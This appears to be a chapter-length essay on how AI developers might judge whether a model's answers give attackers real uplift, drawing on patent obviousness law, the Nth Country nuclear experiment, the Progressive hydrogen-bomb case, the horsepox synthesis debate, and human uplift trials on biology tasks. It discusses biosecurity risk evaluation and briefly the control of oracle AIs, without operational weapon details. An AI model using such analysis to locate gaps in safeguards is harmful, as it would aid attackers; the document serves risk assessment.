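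The patent test for obviousness is a good model for deciding what is derivable, and two of its details would make a developer's check more honest. First, under the USPTO guidelines, an examiner may use common sense to fill a gap in the prior art only with evidence and a reasoned explanation, particularly if the gap is at the heart of the invention. A reviewer who writes "any expert could work this out" should likewise have to name the sources, the steps and the likely time. Second, examiners consider whether other people tried and failed. If many have wanted a solution for years and not found one, it probably wasn't obvious, however simple it looks afterwards.

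Experts can disagree about whether a result was predictable, even within one institution. In 2001, Australian researchers trying to control mice published a surprising result about a mouse virus, which raised fears that someone could apply it to smallpox. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) reports that another group at the same institution thought the result could have been predicted. A result seems more predictable once you have seen it, so a developer should give more weight to predictions people wrote down beforehand.

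The legal scholar Mandel describes patent law's person of ordinary skill as a baseline against which examiners measure innovation. Mandel complains that the Supreme Court issued eight decisions on obviousness without defining the standard. Developers who write "meaningful uplift" into their policies without setting a number for it have much the same problem.

Patent examiners also presume that the skilled person knows all the relevant prior art, including obscure items, which is more than any real person knows. In *In re Hall* (1986), a US appeals court counted a doctoral thesis as public because a German university library had catalogued it. That standard is reasonable for stopping people from claiming a monopoly on old ideas. But hardly any attacker would have come across the thesis, so a developer who used the same standard would classify far too much information as available.

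US export-control rules come closest to writing the availability test into law. The Export Administration Regulations restrict the transfer of dual-use technology to other countries, but they generally exclude unclassified information that is already public and can be shared without restriction. A copy in a public library or on an open website is enough. The exclusion is easy to apply because a lawyer only has to find a public copy, not estimate how many people would have found it without help. However, certain computer files that a machine can use directly to make gun parts remain controlled even when they are online. Regulators evidently worried about how usable those files were as well as whether anyone could get them.

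### When the skilled person has an inventive machine

Derivability depends on what the skilled person can do, and AI is changing that. In *Everything Is Obvious*, Abbott starts from the traditional definition of the skilled person as a worker who does not innovate and has a limited knowledge base. Researchers increasingly use what he calls inventive machines. He argues that once this becomes standard practice in a field, the skilled person should be a person using an inventive machine, or simply the machine. Such a machine can innovate and consider the entire prior art. As machines improve, more inventions become obvious to them, until nothing is left to patent and the patent system in its present form ends.

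The argument has become more pressing since generative AI arrived. Perritt (2026), a law professor, warns that generative AI expands what someone of ordinary skill can do so greatly that it makes all inventions obvious, which threatens the viability of the patent system.

A more capable skilled person means fewer patents, but when a developer uses the same reasoning to decide what a model may say, it means more answers count as derivable and so seem safe to release. If the skilled person may use the model under review, every answer that the model can work out from public sources is derivable by definition, so the check can never block one. Excluding that model but allowing its rivals leads to the moving baseline from the previous section, with the same risk creep.

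A superintelligent answerer makes the problem worse, because a great deal of undiscovered science presumably follows from published facts, for anyone clever enough to derive it. The word "derivable" is useful only if the developer decides in advance how much effort the skilled person may spend and which tools they may use, and excludes the answerer from those tools. Under those limits, an answer that took the answerer a minute but would take a human team thirty years counts as new, even if every premise is already published.

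### Findings that nobody has written down

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that two bodies of published research can together contain a finding that neither states. He called this "undiscovered public knowledge". His first example concerned Raynaud's disease, in which cold makes the blood vessels in the fingers and toes tighten. Some papers reported that fish oil changes the blood, for instance by making it less viscous. Others reported that patients with Raynaud's often had abnormally viscous blood, and that such changes might help them. Swanson inferred that fish oil might help these patients, an idea nobody seemed to have proposed in print.

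Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, counted 25 articles on the fish-oil side of the argument and 34 on the Raynaud's side, with no citations linking the two. In 1988, Swanson reported that researchers at Albany Medical College had run a controlled trial with 32 Raynaud's patients. They concluded that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure". The trial was small and its support cautious, but the result is still impressive for a hypothesis that Swanson, who was not a doctor, had found by reading.

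In general, if one literature shows that A affects B and another shows that B affects C, then A may affect C. Ten years later, when Swanson and Smalheiser (1996) reviewed the work in *Undiscovered Public Knowledge*, they had seven examples. Another early example linked magnesium deficiency to migraine through eleven indirect connections, and more than a dozen research groups later reported results consistent with the link. Swanson and Smalheiser cautioned that such a chain proves nothing by itself and only suggests a link worth investigating.

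They expected many more such links, because the number of possible combinations grows much faster than the literature. A thousand specialties form 499,500 pairs, and ten thousand form almost 50 million. Most pairs contain nothing interesting, and nobody can check them all. Some of the links will be dangerous, and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* notes that Swanson also applied his method to viruses as weapons.

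So a reviewer who finds every premise of an answer in public journals has not shown that the conclusion is public. A search also cannot rule out private knowledge. Swanson and Smalheiser pointed out that they could check only the printed record, and could not know whether someone had privately thought of a link. A state weapons programme may likewise already know something that no search will find, in which case the real q for that attacker is higher than the reviewer's estimate.

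### Selecting, correcting and explaining

Even when software can generate the link automatically, picking it out from the other candidates may take most of the effort. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* describes a program that listed concepts related to Raynaud's disease and ranked them by the number of relationships they shared with it. Fish oil came 1,025th, and 1,512th by a second measure. Swanson did not work from a ranked list, so these ranks don't reflect on his method, but they suggest how much effort it can save to know which candidate to check. Someone with only the first list, checking one candidate a day, would take nearly three years to reach fish oil, while someone who had read Swanson's paper could start with it.

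An answer can also help by correcting public information. Suppose a task has three steps, and the public literature gives four conflicting versions of each, with no sign of which is right. Only one of the 64 possible combinations (4 × 4 × 4) works. An answer that identifies the right versions saves the reader up to 63 failed attempts, even though a search engine could have found every instruction in it. Explanation can matter as much for a reader who has the right source but can't follow it.

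Lewis and colleagues also treat hazardous information as pieces of a puzzle. A piece is less dangerous when many others are still unknown, and the hardest pieces to discover are the most dangerous because they save an attacker the most work. By this reasoning, if nine of the ten claims in an answer are easy to discover, a reviewer should spend most of the time on the tenth.

The hardest part to obtain may not be written down anywhere. People who do skilled practical work rely on tacit knowledge, which they learn through practice and contact with colleagues and often can't fully put into words. Public instructions are therefore less useful than they look, and a model's written answers have the same limitation. But a model that can examine a photograph of a failed attempt and suggest what went wrong may supply some of what the instructions leave out, so a developer can't assume that the need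 for tacit knowledge will hinder attackers as much with the model as without it.

### Three physicists and a library

In 1964, the US government tested derivability directly when its weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two young physicists to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials wanted to know how easily another country, the "Nth", could get the bomb. A third physicist joined in 1965, and one of the original two left in 1966. Records published by the National Security Archive (2025) show that the team finished its design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. A senior designer later told them that the weapon's explosion would have been on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

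Two rules were meant to keep hindsight from influencing the experiment. The physicists could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away the answer through a facial expression, and they had to avoid contact with classified information. They could, however, use the laboratory's computers and get unclassified technical support, which not every small country could have offered.

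A large literature on nuclear physics, reactors, explosives and shock waves was public, most of it published since 1945. The team also knew that a bomb could be built, which the Manhattan Project's scientists had not known at the start. The team itself selected what it needed from the literature, did the calculations and produced the design. By the definitions used here, the design was derivable for physicists like these with three person-years of work.

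James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's summary report, doubted that any three physicists could have done it. The laboratory selected its staff strictly, and these three were in the top quartile of American physicists with doctorates. He also argued that stolen blueprints would convey some basic facts, but that transferring knowledge and understanding was much harder. The experiment ended with a design on paper, whereas a country would also have had to produce the plutonium. An appendix estimated that the facilities for this would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run. The National Security Archive still considers access to such material the most significant barrier.

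Saying that "it was all public" would therefore be true of the physicists' sources but misleading about their result. The government seems to agree, because when the Department of Energy released the reports, its reviewers removed both the design and the whole bibliography of unclassified publications. Anyone could read those publications, but a list chosen by people who had succeeded would save a new team a good part of the three years. The National Security Archive accepts that design information deserves special protection but thinks the reviewers probably went too far in places. It has appealed some of the cuts, arguing that the department may have withheld facts it had already released in another report.

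### The Progressive's hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 a small political magazine, *The Progressive*, sent the Department of Energy a draft article on how a hydrogen bomb works and asked it to check the technical accuracy. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, had written the article to show that official secrecy gave a false sense of security. The government sued to stop publication, and the magazine replied that Morland's information was already in the public domain, where anyone who searched diligently could find it.

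*United States v. Progressive, Inc* (Warren, 1979), the ruling that granted a preliminary injunction, contains an unusually detailed argument about availability. The government conceded that some of the material in Morland's article was public but said that nobody had published its core before. It also claimed the right to censor information from public sources if someone had collected and combined it in a way that made it dangerous. In its view, the article was dangerous because it presented certain concepts together for the first time.

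The physicists disagreed too. Hans Bethe, a leading figure in the wartime bomb project, stated that the article's design concepts did not appear in the public literature, and that he did not believe scientists outside the government's weapons programmes knew them. In the affidavits excerpted in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, one expert saw nothing in the article that a reader could not work out from well-known physical principles. Another replied that the public material did not "compel the derivation of all the essential principles". Both experts could be right, because an idea can follow from textbook physics even when the textbooks don't show which steps lead to it.

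Warren sided mostly with the government. He found that the article contained vital concepts that were not public, and that it described the weapon more fully and accurately than any previous publication. Public sources suggested several possible designs, but none correctly described the type the United States used. He also gave weight to Morland's skill in recognising what was relevant, asking the right questions and guessing correctly, even where the facts were public. He thought the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb also takes a large industry and many scientists. But he believed it could help a medium-sized country avoid unproductive approaches and build one sooner.

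In patent terms, Warren found that no single earlier source anticipated the article, and he seems to have thought that combining the sources was not obvious either. The first finding has better support than the second. One of his arguments was that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, although the defendants called the information easy to get. Patent examiners similarly treat the failure of others as evidence that an invention was not obvious, but that evidence is weak here because countries could have lacked the factories, the materials or the desire, as Warren's own remarks about industry suggest. Morland's success is better evidence that the ideas could be derived, although it doesn't show how many other people could have done the same.

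The claim was also hard for anyone outside the court to check. In a June 1979 recording from MPR (1979), the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said that the injunction prevented him from discussing the article's contents or confirming or denying what others had published. He also said that the *Milwaukee Sentinel* had sent a reporter to public libraries in Milwaukee and Waukegan. That was a sensible way to test the claim, but under the injunction Knoll could not say whether the reporter had found the same information. The government dropped the case in September 1979, after another Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter with much of the same information, and *The Progressive* published the article that autumn.

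### The horsepox paper

In January 2018, researchers at the University of Alberta published a paper on how they had made the horsepox virus from synthetic DNA. Horsepox does not threaten people, but it is related to the smallpox virus, which health workers had eradicated from nature by 1980. The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine. Critics feared that the paper would make it easier to recreate smallpox, and the journal *PLOS Pathogens* invited both sides to set out their views. Coyne (2018), in *Horsepox*, introduced the four responses.

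Noyce and Evans, who co-wrote the paper, defended it in *Synthetic horsepox viruses and the continuing debate about dual use research* (2018), largely on the grounds that the knowledge was already available. They argued that published work already described it well and that many talented scientists around the world could extract it without a blueprint. They added that the work was still difficult because it required advanced training, insider knowledge and uncommon facilities, and because the methods sections of modern papers leave out details that experts take for granted.

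These two arguments are in tension. If the earlier papers omit what experts know, someone without that expertise could not have got the whole method from them, so a detailed account from a team that succeeded may well add something. Noyce and Evans could reply that their methods section leaves things out too. Those omissions limit how much the paper helps a novice, but they are weaker evidence that it is useless to a trained scientist who is missing only a few steps.

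Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, concentrated on what the horsepox paper added. Nobody had published a synthesis of any virus in this family, so the team had reduced uncertainty about whether it would work and had shown how to deal with obstacles. He quoted Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist who advised the World Health Organization on smallpox research, who said the paper contained things he "wouldn't know how to do". Some virologists did not consider it a major technical advance. Inglesby replied that even if they were right, it was unwise to put the full details in one manuscript. Part of the objection to the hydrogen bomb article was likewise that it collected the pieces in one place.

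*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) argues that the horsepox paper mainly drew attention to what was already possible. Anyone familiar with synthetic biology already knew that such viruses could be made, since other teams had assembled far larger genomes. But most people would not have connected that research with dangerous viruses until news reports about horsepox explained the connection in detail. Searching for each claim in the paper would not detect this risk, which Bostrom calls an attention hazard.

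The disagreement is partly about which attackers to worry about. Lewis and colleagues argue that sharing something easy to rediscover does little harm if the likely attackers are few and highly sophisticated, because they probably know it or soon will. But if the attackers are many and unsophisticated, most of them might never make even an easy discovery on their own. Noyce and Evans have a fairly strong case for expert virologists, except for the few steps that were new even to someone like Endy. Their case is weaker for people with some training who would not have thought of the idea or known where to begin.

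Availability also affects the benefit, B. The Alberta team wanted the virus for vaccine research, but Inglesby reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had a horsepox strain and would have been willing to share it. If so, much of the research benefit was available without synthesising the virus, and still more of it without publishing the method. Noyce and Evans mention that synthesis also gave them commercial freedom to operate, which a borrowed strain might not have given them. A developer who subtracts what attackers could get elsewhere should also subtract what honest users could get elsewhere, or the estimate of B will be too high.

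Esvelt argued that each citation of a public hazard makes it a little easier to find, and he deliberately left out citations when he described the worst examples. A thorough availability check raises the same problem, because the reviewer ends up with a list of every claim in a dangerous answer, the best public source for each, and the errors in the other sources. That list could help an attacker more than the original answer, so the developer has to keep it secret. Outsiders then can't verify that the information was already available.

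## Measuring how much an answer adds

An availability check can show that an attacker could find some information, but not how much better the attacker would do with a model that explains it and corrects mistakes. The most direct way to measure this is an uplift trial. One group attempts a task with baseline tools, another attempts it with the same tools plus the model, and the difference between their success rates estimates p₁ − p₀.

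### How an uplift trial works

Researchers can't ask volunteers to attempt a real attack, so they choose a harmless task that needs similar skills. Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested whether AI helps beginners learn the laboratory skills for building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the study's three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Two other tasks tested pipetting and measurement.

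The researchers then recruit people with a set level of skill. Active Site recruited 153 adults, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of practical experience in the relevant techniques. Everyone had safety training and a four-hour introduction to AI models before learning which group they were in, so the groups did not differ in training. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. If the volunteers had chosen their own group, the keener or more technical ones might have picked AI, which would have made the models seem more helpful than they were.

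For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests, because Active Site wanted to measure what the models themselves could do.

Grading has to be blind, since an assessor who expects AI to help may mark its users generously. In Active Site's trial, two couriers collected the samples and mixed the groups, and the assessors saw only code names. Active Site had also registered its main measure of success in advance. It lowered the pass mark for virus production after the trial, but before the analysts knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen a mark to favour either group.

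Finally, the researchers compare the groups as originally assigned. Active Site counted the 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions as failures. Excluding them could have hidden part of the effect, because people who get no useful help may be more likely to give up.

### How a small trial can miss a real effect

Suppose a model doubles a beginner's chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, and researchers test it by comparing ten beginners who use the model with ten who don't. With groups this small, the model's users will do no better than the control group in about 38 per cent of such trials, just by chance. Fewer than one trial in twenty will produce a statistically significant result by the usual 5 per cent standard.

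A trial's statistical power is the probability that it detects an effect of a given size. In this example, 80 per cent power would require more than 150 people in each group. A small trial that finds "no significant uplift" is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a developer who treats it as sufficient is wrongly assuming safety until someone proves harm.

### Trials with written tasks

The early trials mostly had this problem. In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a study in which 36 people worked in teams of three to plan a fictional biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had one of two AI models. RAND found no significant difference in how viable the plans were. Teams with one model scored slightly below the internet-only teams, and teams with the other scored slightly above. With only a dozen plans, chance could easily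 explain both differences. The models also refused some requests, so the study measured the models and their safeguards together.

OpenAI published a larger study the same month, with 50 biologists who had doctorates and 50 students. Half of each group could use a version of GPT-4 with fewer safeguards. On a ten-point scale, the model raised the accuracy of written answers by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant. If the pattern is real, experts gained more than three times as much as students, and the many developers who concentrate on how much models help beginners may be missing the larger effect.

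Such trials remained rare. Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), only Anthropic had run one. In that trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either basic internet resources or the internet plus a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial showed notable uplift and contributed to Anthropic's decision to put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4.

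In a harder trial, Anthropic asked biologists with doctorates to write a step-by-step protocol for reconstructing a virus. It reported the average score (out of 1) with each model and the ratio of that score to the control group's. Dividing the average score by the ratio gives the control group's score, and subtracting the control group's score from the average gives the difference.

| Model | Score with the model | Score with the internet only | Ratio | Difference |
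|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 1.32 | 0.10 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 1.82 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 1.97 | 0.33 |

Opus 4.5 helped only slightly more than Opus 4 as measured by the ratio, but nearly 50% more as measured by the difference. Part of the reason is that both groups had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial and two in the Opus 4 trial, and the extra time raised the control score, which lowers the ratio. The ratio is also limited when scores can't exceed 1. If the control group averages 0.5, even a perfect model can at most double the score.

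Anthropic had announced in advance that a ratio above 2 would be an important signal. The measured ratio was 1.97, with ten people using the model and eleven in the control group. If one person in the control group had scored about 0.06 lower, the ratio would have reached 2. A developer can't determine from a result this imprecise whether the model's true ratio is above 2.

A doubled score is also not a doubled chance of success. Deloitte's rubric had 18 critical failures, any one of which would probably ruin the whole procedure, and protocols written with Opus 4.5 averaged 5.8 of them. As a crude illustration, suppose the 18 failures occur independently and are equally likely. The chance of a protocol with none is then

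(1 − 5.8/18)¹⁸ ≈ 0.001,

or about one in a thousand. The control group's chance was presumably lower still, so the uplift in the sense of p₁ − p₀ could be tiny even though the scores nearly doubled.

Anthropic had a second warning level for this trial, an average below 4.5 critical failures. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that twelve people using Claude Mythos Preview had averaged 4.3, which would have crossed that level, but by then Anthropic had lowered it to 1.8. The new level is easier to defend, because the same crude calculation puts the chance of a flawless protocol at 15 per cent for an average of 1.8 failures and only 0.6 per cent for 4.5. Anthropic had also called the old level highly conservative and warned that it might change. Still, a warning level announced in advance is much less useful if the developer can change it before the next model arrives.

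The April trial also shows how noisy these comparisons are. Its control group had six people. The ten people using Claude Opus 4.6 had three days for the work and made more critical errors on average than an earlier group that used Opus 4.5 and had four days. The newer model may have been less helpful, but the small groups and different deadlines seem likelier explanations. In a separate trial of creative biology, Anthropic found that people with Opus 4.6 performed about twice as well as the control group, but the experts did not broadly judge any plan to be highly creative or likely to succeed.

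Tests in the following months used smaller comparison groups or described none. In June 2026, Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 with seven chemists who used the model and three who used only the internet, and reported significant uplift. For a biological exercise it recruited five teams of three, but described no internet-only teams. A defensive exercise on protecting crops had no control group either. Expert graders estimated that the teams' strategies would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The teams finished in 16 hours, which would be a huge saving, but the 72.5-day figure was not measured.

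The human tests of Mythos 5.1 in September relied on similar judgements. Anthropic asked experts to rate the model's help from 0, for nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, to 4, for rare insights comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Such ratings are much quicker to collect than trial results, but each expert has to imagine how a control group would have done, and the chemists' ratings covered almost the whole scale. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its assessment.

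### Beginners at a computer

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and two universities, gave beginners much more time than most earlier studies had. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without AI. Another 47, who could program, typically did one long task each, either with AI or without it. Those working with AI could use several models together, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

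Beginners' accuracy rose from about 5 per cent without AI to just over 17 per cent with it, which is a ratio of about 3.4 and a difference of 12 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues summarise this as a 4.16-fold gain in accuracy, but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. Beginners with AI beat the experts on three of the four question sets that had an expert score, although those experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI.

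The models gave no advantage on one virology task, where the internet-only group scored 0.58 and the AI group 0.53. The researchers had given every participant the published paper on which the task was based, and they suspect that participants therefore had to read the right source but not find it. If so, much of the models' help on other tasks may have come from finding and selecting public information. This explanation is tentative because an omission in the instructions and some refusals by the models also affected the task.

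Models working alone often did better than beginners working with them. Some participants evidently rejected good answers or didn't ask for them. A trial measures what a particular group got from a model in the time available, and a more practised group might get much more.

### Beginners in a laboratory

In the laboratory, four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI cutting a beginner's chance of success to about a quarter, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

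Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the AI group would succeed. The tasks turned out to be much harder, and only 6.6 per cent of the control group succeeded. At that rate, even with 153 participants, far more than in any earlier laboratory study of the question, the trial had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have meant a rise to about 12 per cent.

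AI looks more helpful in the results for individual tasks. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When the researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, 21 of them were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the control group. They also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result, but it is consistent with the small gains on individual tasks and steps.

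The comparison between cell culture and the computer-based study depends on the choice of measure. Cell culture success rose by 13.5 percentage points, slightly more than the 12-point rise in the accuracy of written answers. As a ratio, the written gain was 3.4 and the laboratory gain only about 1.2. Someone arguing that AI is transforming beginners' abilities will quote the written study's ratio, but the percentage-point gains, which show how many more people succeed, are about equal.

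### Why the written and laboratory results differ

In a written task, a participant can copy the model's answer. Zhang and colleagues found signs that answers from the AI group often contained text the model had written, so the graders were partly marking the model's work. In a laboratory, the participant has to carry out the advice, and sterile technique or the look of a healthy cell is hard to learn from text. Both groups in the Active Site trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Anthropic had argued, in an account of its biological risk research, that a model could offer real-time help that a website cannot, which seems a reasonable expectation despite this result.

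Beginners also have trouble noticing bad advice. For the DNA assembly task, the models frequently suggested wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but got them right about as often. An expert might have caught the errors. Experts usually write benchmark questions in technical language, so the results can make a model look more useful to beginners than it is.

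Practice with AI may matter too, though the evidence is mixed. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, though doing so might have helped with troubleshooting. But people who used the models more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more successful at cell culture. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the control group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

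Scoring adds to the gap. Written trials give partial credit for a half-right protocol, while laboratory trials count a failed experiment as a failure however good the first few steps were. Written trials are therefore more sensitive to small improvements, though laboratory results are more relevant to harm. Even the laboratory trial left out some of the hardest work. Active Site supplied the equipment and materials and separated the tasks, so nobody had to set up a laboratory or run the whole process from start to finish.

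METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped run the Active Site trial, reports that the result surprised most experts and forecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk. It also cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate real effects. They could understate them because an attacker may have months to learn how to use a model, or access to better tools that other people have built around it. They could also overstate them, since an attacker has no laboratory manager ordering supplies.

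### Who counts as a control

A control group is supposed to have only the baseline tools, but this is hard to ensure now that many people use AI every day. Active Site blocked AI tools on its own laptops and network, banned homework and stopped participants from posting questions on forums. Four of the 76 people in the control group still admitted occasionally using AI for study help, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

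Wider cheating would make a model look safer than it is. Suppose a model raises success from 10 to 30 per cent, but a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and gets the full benefit. The control group's success rate is then 15 per cent, so the measured difference falls from 20 points to 15 and the ratio from 3 to 2, although the model is just as helpful. Zhang and colleagues could monitor use of AI on their own platform but not elsewhere. They relied partly on participants having little reason to cheat, since most people doing the written tasks earned an hourly wage without bonuses. That pay arrangement may also have given them less reason to persist than a determined attacker has.

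The same problem now arises even when participants are honest, because search engines often display an AI-written answer above the results. Active Site blocked these summaries, and Zhang and colleagues told the control group to use a search tab without them. Excluding the summaries suits a fixed baseline without AI, but a trial with a moving baseline would have to give the control group the other models available today.

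Blocking AI doesn't recreate an earlier year either. Anthropic used its 2023 baseline for Claude Opus 4.6, but a volunteer in 2026 searches a web with three more years of papers, videos and AI-written pages, which may raise the control score. Habit could lower it, because someone used to asking a chatbot may search less skilfully than a similar person did in 2021. These errors might cancel out, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

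New models also come out faster than trials can test them. METR counts four frontier models released during the Active Site trial. Participants could switch to some of them, but one came out only in the last week. The results appeared in February 2026, and by September Anthropic was testing Mythos 5.1, several generations newer than anything in the trial. A published result is therefore best read as an estimate for an old model, and a reassuring result goes out of date sooner than a worrying one because later models are generally more capable.

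METR suggests running large trials perhaps twice a year and using them to check the quicker tests that developers apply to every model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as building some well-known biology benchmarks. METR considers skilled staff a bigger obstacle than money, because four people worked on the trial for more than a year. The proposal makes sense only when a developer can tighten safeguards after a bad result. A developer who plans to release a model's weights would need the result before release, because they can't tighten safeguards afterward.

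Trials of expert teams working on something new would be even harder. Researchers would struggle to recruit enough experts and to define success, and a control group cannot score points for knowledge that nobody has yet.

### Estimating the risk from expert judgement

A developer who can't wait for a trial can ask experts to estimate the uplift and feed their answers into a model of the whole attack. Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management, describe how to do this in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025). They developed the method mainly on cyberattacks.

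The analysts begin by choosing scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For each scenario they then break the yearly harm into parts:

harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success.

An attacker has to get through several stages, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances at each stage. The analysts next estimate each part for a baseline of attackers who use little or no AI. To find what one new release adds, they would have to run the calculation twice, once with the models already available and once with the new one included.

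Analysts next choose evidence about the model's abilities, such as its score on a benchmark, and ask experts how each part of the harm would change at a given score. The experts give a most likely value and a range, discuss their reasons and can revise their answers. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws thousands of random values from those ranges and multiplies the parts together, which produces a spread of possible harms. Analysts can then say, for example, that there is a 10 per cent chance that yearly damage exceeds a billion dollars.

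This example uses invented numbers. Fifty criminal groups each attempt four attacks a year, each attack must get through five stages, and each success does $200,000 of damage. If an attacker without AI has a 60 per cent chance of getting through each stage, an attack succeeds 0.6⁵ ≈ 8 per cent of the time and the expected damage is about $3.1 million a year. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 75 per cent, an attack succeeds 24 per cent of the time and the expected damage triples to $9.5 million. If another 25 groups also start making attacks because AI is available, it rises to $14.2 million.

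An uplift trial could have measured the improvement at each stage but not the extra groups, because researchers decide how many people take part. This is the best argument for the method. It also shows how modest gains at each stage can add up to a large change in harm, which matters for interpreting results like Active Site's, where AI helped a little with most steps.

Errors add up in the same way. If the experts are unsure whether the chance at each stage is 70 or 80 per cent, the chance of the whole attack could be anywhere from 17 to 33 per cent. The experts may also be wrong in the same direction. Before the Active Site results came out, a panel of specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the control group and 27 per cent of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The real figures were 6.6 and 5.2 per cent. The panel had good benchmark scores to work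 from, and a method that uses expert judgement to convert such scores into uplift could easily have made the same mistake.

Murray and colleagues acknowledge that scarce data on real harm from AI makes their models hard to check. They still see some use in the numbers, because if they predict a tenfold rise in damage and are clearly wrong, analysts can correct the model. Trials and expert estimates probably work best together. Trials can measure the chance of success at a few stages, and experts can estimate what trials can't measure, such as how many people would attempt an attack.

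### No number for "material"

Even with a perfect measurement, a developer would still have to decide how much uplift is acceptable, and published thresholds such as "material" uplift help little because they have no numbers. Murray and colleagues object that predictions using words like "significantly" are hard to prove wrong, so people learn little from bad ones. They also object that the frameworks set limits on what models can do rather than on the harm that may follow. US aviation rules, by contrast, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing happen less than once in a billion flying hours.

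Anthropic's explanation of its biology safeguards for Claude Fable 5 comes close to defining uplift. Anthropic says the model could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning "capabilities they could not find anywhere else". This is the counterfactual test, but it treats uplift as something a model either gives or doesn't. It would not settle a case like the Active Site trial, where AI may have made people about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at things they could also learn from YouTube. A developer could call that figure meaningful because it is above 1, or immaterial because it is below 2, without contradicting any published threshold.

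A government or company could set a numerical limit on uplift by working backwards from the harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked forecasters what a future version of the Active Site trial would imply for the world. They associated a fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The likelihood could plausibly rise less than the uplift because beginners are only one source of the risk. If they accounted for a quarter of it and AI multiplied their part by five, the total would be 0.75 + 5 × 0.25 = 2 times the original. A government or company that considered a doubling intolerable could then set its limit somewhere below a fivefold uplift. The limit would be as uncertain as the forecast, but outsiders could at least see when a model had exceeded it.

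## What the test says about an answer that is new to everyone

An uplift trial is informative only if the participants without the model have some chance of success, and they have none if only the model could have given the answer. A superintelligent model would give many such answers, and its developer would need a way to tell which are safe to share.

In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom conclude that an oracle, which acts on the world only by answering questions, might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. They spend much of the paper on ways to control an oracle, but even a perfectly obedient one would give true answers to whoever asked, and some of those people would use the answers to do harm.

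### The objection

One objection to using counterfactual availability for a superintelligent system is that the test can't separate new treatments from new weapons. People would value the system for answers they couldn't get anywhere else. A developer who shares only what is available elsewhere would therefore have to withhold every answer that made the system worth building, including cancer treatments, along with any new weapons. The developer could instead check each answer against a list of known dangers and share whatever isn't on it. But a weapon that nobody has thought of won't be on the list, so this rule would release new weapons along with new treatments.

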